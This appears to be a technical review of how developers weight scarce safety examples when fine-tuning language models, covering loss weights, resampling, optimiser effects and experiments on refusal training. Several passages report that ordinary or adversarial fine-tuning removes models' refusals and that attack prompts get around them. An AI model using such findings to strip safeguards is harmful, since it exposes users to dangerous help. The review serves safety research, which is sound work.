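# Weighting safety examples in language model fine-tuning when safety data is scarce

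## Why a few safety examples count for little in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a purpose such as solving mathematics problems or answering a company's customers. Developers also use it to teach models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse. Ordinary fine-tuning counts every training example equally. If a few dozen examples teach safe behaviour and several thousand teach something else, the few dozen have little effect on the finished model. Example weighting methods make some examples count more than others. In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, Wu (2026) lists reweighting, data selection and data augmentation among the main ways to get more out of training data.

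### The loss and its weights

The most common form of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only on raw text, which may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. After SFT on questions and answers, the model answers the question instead. SFT uses the same loss function as the first training, except that developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write responses and not user queries.

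Write $x$ for a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_d)$ for a response of $d$ tokens, $z$ for the two together and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, define the loss on one example as

$$\ell(\theta; z) = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \log P_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th. The loss is small when the model finds the given response likely. SFT lowers the average over all $N$ examples:

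$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

Each training step moves $\theta$ against the gradient of this average, meaning away from the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so every example pushes on the model with the same factor of $1/N$. Now put a number $w_i$ in front of each example:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

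That number is the example weight, $w_i$. It multiplies the example's loss, and so its gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every $w_i$ to 1, which gives the plain average, but nobody chose these equal weights with safety in mind. Hard selection, which keeps some examples and discards the rest, uses only weights of 0 and 1.

Weighting examples equally can mean more than one thing. The loss above divides by the length of the response. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of the whole response in the SFT objective without dividing by length, so a 200-token solution contributes 200 terms and a 12-token refusal contributes 12. When refusals are shorter than task responses, counting by token reduces their part in training, even if no one chose to weight them less.

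In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 7,168 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and added one safety example for every 100 problems. That makes about 72 safety examples, each a harmful request with a refusal. With equal weights, they carry 72 / 7,240, or 1.0%, of the total weight. If training used batches of eight, more than nine in ten batches would contain no safety example. Zhang and colleagues chose which safety examples to add but did not weight them. If a developer gave each one a weight of 10, their share would rise to 720 / 7,888, or 9.1%. A weight of about 100 would raise it to half.

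These are shares of the total weight, which match shares of the loss only if safety and ordinary examples have similar losses. A model that already refuses most harmful requests has a low loss on refusals, so it learns little from them. Giving the 72 examples more weight also doesn't make them cover any new requests.

Safety data also comes as preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For a request about robbing a bank, the better ("chosen") response might be a refusal and the worse ("rejected") one a plan. A weight can multiply the loss on a pair just as it multiplies the loss on a single example.

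### Why safety data is scarce

Safety data that a developer can trust for a particular model and set of rules is scarce. That is why a developer might have only seventy-two examples even though, as Zhang and colleagues themselves point out, researchers have published large safety datasets that anyone can reuse.

Safety examples are scarce partly because they take labour to produce. Good safety data is expensive and often needs manual curation, according to Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their own pool held 2,483 examples, made by rewriting harmful prompts as instructions and having a language model write safe responses. The prompts came from a collection of attacks published by the AI company Anthropic. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, add that some safety data requires collecting real unsafe examples, and that the rules often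 change before the data exists. They give the example of the agent software OpenClaw, whose rapid rise led governments to issue safety policies urgently while training data for the new requirements remained scarce. A developer in that position can train on the little new data available and risk damaging what the model already knew, or retrain on everything at great expense.

Language models can write safety data themselves, which somewhat weakens the argument that such data is scarce. Wu and colleagues have a strong model invent requests that violate a given policy. But they report that quality is uneven, especially in new or specialised domains that the strong model covers poorly, and they filter the results before training.

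Safety examples may also differ from the task data in format and style, and their answers may differ from anything the target model would write. Adding more examples does not fix this mismatch. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, mixing in 1% safety data drawn at random from one public dataset reduced unsafe behaviour in Llama3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, but the same amount from another dataset sharply increased it. Pham and colleagues found that too much safety data makes a model refuse harmless questions. A developer may therefore have good reason to use only a small set even when more examples are available.

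### Two problems that share a name

The literature uses "scarce safety data" for two situations, and the weights do different jobs in each.

In one setting, the developer adds a few safety examples to ordinary task data, trains on both, and tries to get as much safe behaviour as possible from the safety examples. Pham and colleagues do this by adding between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions with responses, so that safety examples make up between 0.25% and about 5% of the data. The natural approach here is to choose the safety examples well or to raise their weights.

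In the other case, the task data itself may be unsafe. Shen and colleagues describe a company that fine-tunes its model on data uploaded by customers, and also a dataset too large for people to check by hand. Some of the examples may pair harmful requests with helpful answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, recount earlier work in which only 340 adversarial examples removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4. The company does have a small set of examples that it has verified as safe, called a trusted safe set. It can weight each task example by how well training on it agrees with the safe set, and many of these weights should be close to zero.

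When a weighting method improves safety in a setting where some of the fine-tuning data is suspect, the whole gain might come from dropping bad examples rather than from finer differences in weight.

### How harmless data weakens safety

Filtering out harmful examples is not enough, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After 200 training steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, it began to lay out a plan. It still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K.

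They repeated this kind of test on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the increase. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs on the seven main models, raising harmful compliance by a median of 22 points. Mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged, though GSM8K raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points.

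Even a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning data can make a model much less safe. Guo and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its rate of unsafe answers to harmful test prompts rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, the rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

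The risk from narrow tasks is less settled. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on task data, including GSM8K, substantially reduced safety, and that raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold reduced it further. The higher rate also tended to improve task accuracy, so a user with no harmful intent has a reason to choose it. Cao and colleagues used the same higher rate and saw little harm from GSM8K in most models. But they trained on 1,600 examples, compared with 7,168 for Zhang and colleagues, and adapted fewer parts of the network. These differences may explain some of the disagreement.

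*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety: safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, depend on a sparse set of parameters, or give way when the new data resembles the old safety data. Other researchers blame a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested that idea by picking the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Under one of two ranking methods, this reduced the damage, but the model still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful prompts. Training on answers that differ from the model's own also seems to matter. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in the data with the model's own answers to the same questions, most of the harm disappeared.

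Fine-tuning seems unlikely to make a model forget how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the states at the end of the request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. Guo and colleagues found that starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. If models still recognize harmful requests and only the link between recognition and refusal has weakened, they have less to relearn from a small safety set than if they had forgotten the distinction.

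### How researchers score the result

The main measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. A judge, now usually another language model, classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

Some judges give a graded harmfulness score instead. Pham and colleagues use a score from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm) and report its average. *DataShield* (2026) combines the two kinds of measure. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the percentage of answers that score 4 or 5, so an answer rated 3 counts as safe, just like one rated 1.

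A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Task accuracy measures how well the model does the task it was fine-tuned for. For GSM8K, it is the share of problems where the model's final number is exactly right.

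These figures are hard to compare across papers. Guo and colleagues use a single benchmark with GPT-4o mini as the judge, while Zhang and colleagues average three benchmarks and use Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. A rate of 30% in one paper and 20% in the other would not show which model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and the judges measure it accurately, and that published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

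The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96.0% success rate for one method of getting around refusals when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model applied stricter criteria. Many of the supposed successes from one of the tested models were only translations of the request back into English. Judges agree much more often when they only have to decide whether the model complied; the two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues agreed on 98.7% of the answers from their LoRA models. Agreement is worse for subtler harms. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better with explicit content such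 as violence.

Results also vary by chance, even with the prompts and the judge held fixed. Fraser and colleagues ran one fine-tuning recipe with several random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples, and the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Across the models and datasets that Cao and colleagues tested, changing only the seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A three-point lead for one weighting method over another in a single run is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

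## What a weight changes during training, and when it stops mattering

In practice, each training step uses only a small batch of examples. With example weights, a step on a batch of $B$ examples is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} w_i\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A weight of 10 makes an example push ten times as hard whenever it comes up, but doesn't make it come up more often. A developer who wants that can put ten copies of the example in the dataset, or draw it ten times as often when filling the batches.

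### Weighting, repeating and sampling

Many researchers treat weighting examples, duplicating them and sampling them more often as interchangeable, and on average they are. For the 72 safety examples among the GSM8K mathematics problems, including each one ten times or drawing it ten times as often gives the same 9.1% share as a weight of 10. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that weighting the loss and changing the sampling rate are equivalent if every step uses the whole dataset.

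The methods differ in real training, which uses small batches. With a higher weight, more than nine in ten batches of eight still contain no safety example, whereas with ten copies or tenfold sampling, 53.5% contain at least one. Weighting therefore trains the model on mathematics alone for many steps at a time, with a few large updates towards refusal, while the other methods make smaller updates more often. Copying and sampling are nearly the same, except that each safety example appears exactly ten times per epoch (one pass through the data) with copying and ten times on average with random sampling.

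The batch size also matters if the training code divides by the sum of the weights in each batch instead of by $B$. A batch with one safety example of weight 10 and seven mathematics problems then gives the safety example 10/17 of the total weight. Such batches are rare, however, so the safety examples' average share is only 4.6%, half of what the developer intended. With a batch size of one, the weight cancels out.

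An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out how much noise weighting adds. Suppose a group makes up a share $f$ of the data and the developer wants it to have a share $a$ of the influence. If $g$ is the group's gradient, its contribution to the average squared gradient is

$$a\,g^2 \;\text{ with resampling}, \qquad \frac{a^2}{f}\,g^2 \;\text{ with weighting}.$$

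The second is larger by a factor of $a/f$, which is about 9 for the 72 safety examples.

This noise can push a model out of a good solution. An and colleagues built a toy problem with one parameter and two valleys in the loss. The deeper valley belonged to a group that supplied 10% of the data but should have had 60% of the influence, so its weight was 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, weighted training that started near the deeper valley's minimum soon ended up in the other valley, while resampled training stayed there. Their stability conditions for this problem simplify to $\eta w \le 2$ for weighting and $\eta \le 2$ for resampling, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the weight. With weighting, a larger weight therefore requires a smaller learning rate.

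Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, also pointed out that multiplying a gradient by $h$ differs from training on the example $h$ times, because the loss is curved and the gradient changes after each step. In a linear model with squared loss, one ordinary step might remove 30% of the error on an example. Ten such steps leave $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, of the error. One step with a weight of 10 moves the prediction by 300% of the error, so it overshoots and ends up twice as far from the target on the other side. A milder version of this happens when a language model learns a refusal. The gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes likely, so later copies of the example have less effect, but a weight multiplies the large first gradient.

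### Clipping and adaptive optimisers

Gradient clipping, a standard part of language model training, can remove some of a weight's effect. It shortens any batch gradient that exceeds a set length. If a heavily weighted refusal makes a batch gradient five times the allowed length, clipping removes four fifths of it, including most of the extra push the weight was meant to add. Clipping is much less likely if the refusal instead appears ten separate times at normal weight.

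The other is the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients. Consider a parameter that only safety examples move, and suppose they appear in a fraction $f$ of the steps, with gradient $g$ and weight $w$. The average gradient is $fwg$ and the root mean square is $\sqrt{f}\,wg$, so their ratio is $\sqrt{f}$, which does not depend on $w$. In this idealised case, ten times the weight would have almost no effect on how far the parameter moves, but ten times the frequency would move it about three times as far. Most parameters also receive gradients from the task data, which keep the divisor from growing in proportion to the weight, so the weight retains some of its effect. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) makes the general point that, in language model fine-tuning, the weights that most reduce a target loss at the next step depend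 on the optimiser as well as on the examples.

Experiments with Adam favour resampling over weighting, though sometimes only slightly. An and colleagues trained a small network to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, on data with about eight refusals for every acceptance. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random acceptance above a random refusal. The average over ten runs was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with resampling.

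Li and colleagues ran the closest test on language data. They trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones, so Romanian made up about 1% of the data, much like the safety examples above. The variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with sampling, and the models learned Romanian faster with sampling. Given enough steps, both methods reached the same validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training), as the theory predicts. But fine-tuning is usually short, so training may end before weighting catches up.

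### Effective sample size and memorised refusals

However a developer gives a few examples more influence, the model ends up relying on less data. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula for the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ comes from the variance of an average. The plain average of $n$ independent measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, the same as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ measurements.

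If 20 of 100 examples have weight 10 and the other 80 have weight 1, the weights sum to 280 and their squares sum to 2,080, so the effective sample size is 280² / 2,080, or about 38. For the mixture of 72 safety examples and 7,168 mathematics problems, a weight of 10 on the safety examples lowers the effective sample size from 7,240 to about 4,330, and a weight of 100 lowers it to about 284. As the weight grows further, the effective sample size falls towards 72, the number of safety examples. The same arithmetic applies to copies, since ten copies of a refusal contain no more information than one.

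A low effective sample size can be harmless. The formula treats all examples as equally informative, so the result drops even if the 80 low-weight examples were wrong and a developer would want to lose them. When safety data is scarce, though, a low effective sample size points to a real danger. If most of the 72 refusals open with the same apology, or most of the requests mention bombs, a model trained with heavy weights on those examples can reduce its loss by memorising the phrasings instead of learning what makes a request harmful.

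A weight of 10 over three epochs has roughly the same effect as thirty ordinary passes over each safety example, at least until the example's gradient shrinks. Thirty passes are enough for language models to memorise their data. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models on long worked solutions and measured how often each model's top prediction matched the next token in the training data. This accuracy was about 76% after one epoch, 84% to 88% after four and 98% to 100% after sixteen. It depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on dataset size.

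The evidence conflicts on whether memorisation does harm. Kopiczko and colleagues found that it helped. One model trained for 128 epochs on 400 solutions beat the same model trained once on 51,200 solutions by 12 to 26 percentage points on hard reasoning tests, partly because models trained on a single pass often failed to finish their answers. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite on customers' data for tasks such as support and security. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh examples lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

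Refusals seem more like the second case. A refusal is short and the model already knows how to write one, so it learns little about form from repetition. It needs to learn which requests to refuse, and that depends on variety in the safety set. Ordinary accuracy scores may not reveal the problem. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models whose test accuracy stayed stable while their robustness and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of data got worse. A safety test made of requests similar to the training set could miss the damage in the same way.

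Li and colleagues found that oversampling caused this kind of overfitting on Romanian before the larger language had finished training. Their remedy, Cooldown, oversamples the scarce data heavily at first and then returns it to its natural share. In a test on eight languages, this improved translation into the scarcest ones by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, compared with no oversampling. It lowered scores for the most plentiful languages by 0.2 points, while oversampling throughout lowered them by 1.7.

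### The perfect-fit objection

There is a more basic worry about example weights. Suppose some setting of the parameters, $\theta^*$, fits every training example perfectly, so that $\ell(\theta^*; z_i) = 0$ for all $i$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta^*; z_i) = 0$$

for any positive weights. The weights are supposed to settle trade-offs between examples, but here there are none to settle. Large neural networks often can fit their training data perfectly, so weights might affect only the path that training takes or its speed.

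Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, made the fading effect of weights a prominent concern ("importance weighting" is the older name for example weighting). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they found no clear relation between the weights and that number. Networks with different weights agreed on test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reran the experiment, also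 on images, and again found that the effect faded with training.

Many different parameter settings may fit the data perfectly, and the argument above doesn't rule out that the weights decide which one training reaches. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the weights have no such effect in linear models with squared loss and more parameters than examples, provided the training error goes to zero. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so training can only move the parameters along combinations of those vectors, whatever the weights. Exactly one point within reach fits all the data, so the model must end up there, even if the weights change during training. The researchers also extended the result to very wide neural networks and showed that regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong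 enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

The mathematics is different for classifiers because their usual loss approaches zero without reaching it. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain why the effect of weights fades in terms of the boundary between classes that gradient descent tends towards.

The objection applies only to positive weights. An example with a weight of zero drops out of the loss, so the model no longer has to fit it. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class from the training set changed the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. This suggests that removing harmful examples from a company's customer data could have a lasting effect, while giving them a weight of 0.1 would only delay the damage.

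### Why fine-tuning usually stops earlier

The main reply is that fine-tuning rarely lasts long enough for the weights to stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton's own results support this. When they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the results with the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Current fine-tuning is also brief. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss got worse after about two epochs and that further training eroded the models' general ability to follow instructions. At two epochs, the models in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues still mispredicted about a fifth of the training tokens. Neither group varied example weights, so their results show that the objection's main condition is often not met, but not how much the weights matter in those cases.

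The stopping point is part of the weighting method, because two weighting schemes that differ after 500 steps may agree after 50,000. A weighted run with a higher learning rate or more epochs than its baseline isn't a fair test of the weights.

Another, weaker reply is that fine-tuning often trains few parameters. Even LoRA leaves more than enough capacity for a perfect fit. The LoRA setups that O'Neill and colleagues used trained between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters and still achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. For a model with eight billion parameters, even 3.1% is about 250 million, far more than the number of examples. But *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that LoRA models reproduce much less of their training text than fully fine-tuned ones, across different amounts of duplication, so LoRA may slow the approach to a perfect fit.

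Weights can also have a lasting effect when the data contains contradictions. Suppose the same harmful prompt appears with a refusal of weight $a$ and with a helpful answer of weight $b$. No model can give both responses a probability of one, so the loss is lowest when it refuses with probability $a/(a+b)$. This is 50% with equal weights and 91% if the refusal has 10 times the weight of the answer. But the prompts have to be nearly identical, or the model can memorise a different response to each. When Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of their images, the network memorised the errors, and the weights still made little difference.

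Between the extremes of perfect fit and unlimited data, weights work but may need to be larger than they seem. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied classifiers in which only the last layer is retrained. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data and there are $\delta$ parameters per example, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

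$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one parameter for every five examples, the weight should be 7, although the ratio of the class sizes is only 4. No finite weight is enough once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, which for a class that makes up 1% of the data happens at one parameter per 50 examples. The formula assumes idealised data and squared loss, so it can't be used to set the weights for a language model, but it shows why the ratio of the class sizes is only a starting point.

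### Weighting against filtering in language models

If discarding data has a more lasting effect than weighting it, filtering should do better in a direct comparison. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, though for critique rather than safety. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved mathematics problems and judged whether its solutions were correct. Wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones, so the training data for the judging task was unbalanced.

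They tried two corrections. One made the reward for a right judgement inversely proportional to how common that kind of solution was. If a quarter of the solutions were correct, recognising a correct one would earn 1.4 and recognising a wrong one 0.47, instead of 0.7 for both. The other kept one correct and one wrong solution per problem and discarded any problem whose solutions were all correct or all wrong.

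| Training data for critique | Accuracy in judging solutions | Accuracy in solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random sample, rewards reweighted | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| Filtered | 78.6% | 59.3% |

Reweighting achieved about two thirds of the filter's gain in judging and a third of its gain in solving. Besides balancing the two classes, the filter removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model and matched each correct solution with a wrong one to the same problem. Some of its advantage may come from this better choice of problems, which weighting by class could not reproduce.

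*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* reaches the opposite conclusion about language model training in general. According to its abstract, filtering and resampling often discard the diversity of the data, and adjusting the loss weights during training gives better generalisation. The two results are compatible if the value of filtering depends on how much data there is to spare. Yang and colleagues could discard solutions freely because the model kept producing new ones. Stromberg and colleagues, working with limited data, found that weighting worked better than cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one. A developer with 72 safety examples who balanced the data that way would have to throw out 99% of the mathematics problems.

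## How far a small safety set goes without individual weights

A developer with a small safety set can mix it into the task data and train with every example weighted equally. This baseline does better than you would expect from the small share of safety data, and any scheme that gives examples individual weights has to beat it.

### A few hundred examples in the mixture

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is the usual reference point. The researchers drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's collection of attacks. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the questions as instructions and write safe answers, mostly refusals, which they reviewed by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA. These were base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow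 instructions or refuse them. When trained on Alpaca alone, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand.

Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and using 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but over-refusal increased. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

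Bianchi and colleagues increased the share and variety of safety data together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Going from 100 to 2,000 examples raises the share from 0.5% to 9.1% and also adds 1,900 new requests. Giving the original 100 examples a weight of 20 would produce the same 9.1% share with no new requests. If that worked as well as using 2,000 examples, weighting could replace collecting more data, but they did not run this comparison.

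In another experiment from the same paper, models trained on safety examples written as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same examples rewritten as instructions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking in. This suggests that weighting cannot make up for a kind of example the safety set lacks, since raising the weight of the questions would still not show the model a refused instruction.

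### What proportions researchers use now

There is no standard proportion of safety data. Bianchi and colleagues could not study the data behind Llama 2 or ChatGPT because the developers had not released it, and more recent research mixtures differ greatly. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses 10,000 records for supervised fine-tuning. Its default mixture is half safety prompts and half general ones, with school mathematics making up 6% of the total. It also tests all-safety and all-general mixtures for comparison.

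A safety share of one half is about ten times the highest share that Bianchi and colleagues thought necessary, though the two mixtures serve different purposes. A developer building a general chat model from public datasets can easily find 5,000 safety prompts. The developer with only 72 could reach one half only by weighting or repeating them very heavily, or by discarding almost all the task data.

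The absolute sizes of safety datasets vary just as much. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, list public sets ranging from 1,000 examples (STAR-1, for reasoning models) to 334,000 (BeaverTails). A proportion alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a model can learn from the safety data.

### Training away from unsafe answers

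In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) tried to learn more from each safety item. Their safety data consists of 1,000 harmful answers and no refusals. To collect the answers, they fine-tuned a base model on Alpaca, asked it for harmful things and used OpenAI's moderation service to pick out the harmful responses. They then started again from the base model and trained it on 20,000 Alpaca examples in the usual way, while pushing it away from the harmful answers. Developers can get such answers easily because a model without safety training produces them.

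The simpler of their two ways to push the model away is a likelihood penalty. For a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr),$$

which is large when the model finds the harmful answer likely and close to zero when it doesn't. The penalty takes no account of what the model writes instead. If a harmful answer contains the word "bomb", moving the probability to "explosive" lowers the penalty as much as moving it to "sorry".

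The semantic loss is meant to fix this. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each token; tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Let $e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$, scaled to length 1. At step $t$ of a harmful answer, the model's average predicted embedding is

$$m_t = \sum_v P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e_v,$$

and the loss on the answer is

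$$-\sum_t \lVert e_{y_t} - m_t \rVert^2.$$

Training lowers this loss by moving the average prediction away from the harmful token. Switching from "bomb" to "explosive" hardly changes $m_t$, so it barely lowers the loss. Each term is at most 4, which bounds the push away from the harmful token.

Lu and colleagues derive the loss from the earth mover's distance, the least cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between tokens. Here, moving probability between two tokens costs 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. They regard the exact distance as expensive to compute and prove that their squared distance, divided by a large constant, is a lower bound for it. In this setting, however, the exact distance is cheap. The data puts all its probability on one harmful token, so there is only one way to move it, and the cost is $1 - e_{y_t}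 \cdot m_t$. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert e_{y_t} - m_t \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - e_{y_t} \cdot m_t) - (1 - \lVert m_t \rVert^2).$$

The loss therefore rewards twice the exact distance and also rewards a longer $m_t$, which the model gets by concentrating its probability on tokens with similar embeddings. Some of the benefit could come from this extra push towards confident predictions.

The whole safety part of the training loss has a single weight, $\lambda$, and the items in it have no individual weights. Lu and colleagues compared both losses with safe demonstrations, the method of Bianchi and colleagues, in which the model learns to reproduce safe answers to harmful prompts. These are the numbers of harmful answers that LLaMA 7B gave to 518 harmful prompts, along with the values of $\lambda$:

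| Safety items beside 20,000 ordinary ones | Semantic loss | Likelihood penalty | Safe demonstrations | $\lambda$, semantic loss | $\lambda$, likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0.83 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 1 | 13 | 27 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 4 | 12 | 50 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 80 | 9.0 | 20.0 |

With 100 items, the semantic loss led to the fewest harmful answers. The other three models, LLaMA 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave 5 to 10 harmful answers with the semantic loss, 16 to 74 with the penalty and 75 to 88 with safe demonstrations. Most of the failures with safe demonstrations were on one test set, which asks for hateful statements about groups of people and drew 70 of LLaMA 7B's 80 harmful answers. With 1,000 items, the semantic loss had only a small advantage, and Llama 3.1 did better with safe demonstrations, giving one harmful answer compared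 with four for the semantic loss.

A hundred items were enough for plain requests, but with so few, the semantic loss's advantage over safe demonstrations mostly disappeared under attack. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o write prompts designed to get around the models' refusals. With 1,000 items, these attacks succeeded 20% of the time against models trained with the semantic loss and 60% against models trained on safe demonstrations. With 100 items, the rates were 63% and 70%. The percentages fit a test of 46 attacks, which would make the gap with 100 items only three attacks.

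### The weight hidden in the comparison

The semantic loss had another advantage besides its use of meaning. In a batch with $K$ ordinary examples and $B-K$ safety items, Lu and colleagues give the loss as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{ordinary}} \ell_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{B-K}\sum_{\text{safety}} \ell_j.$$

The loss averages safety examples and ordinary examples separately. In a batch of 96 with only one safety example, that example counts as much as the other 95 together when $\lambda$ is 1. With $\lambda = 9$, the value used with 100 safety examples, it has 855 times the weight of an ordinary example.

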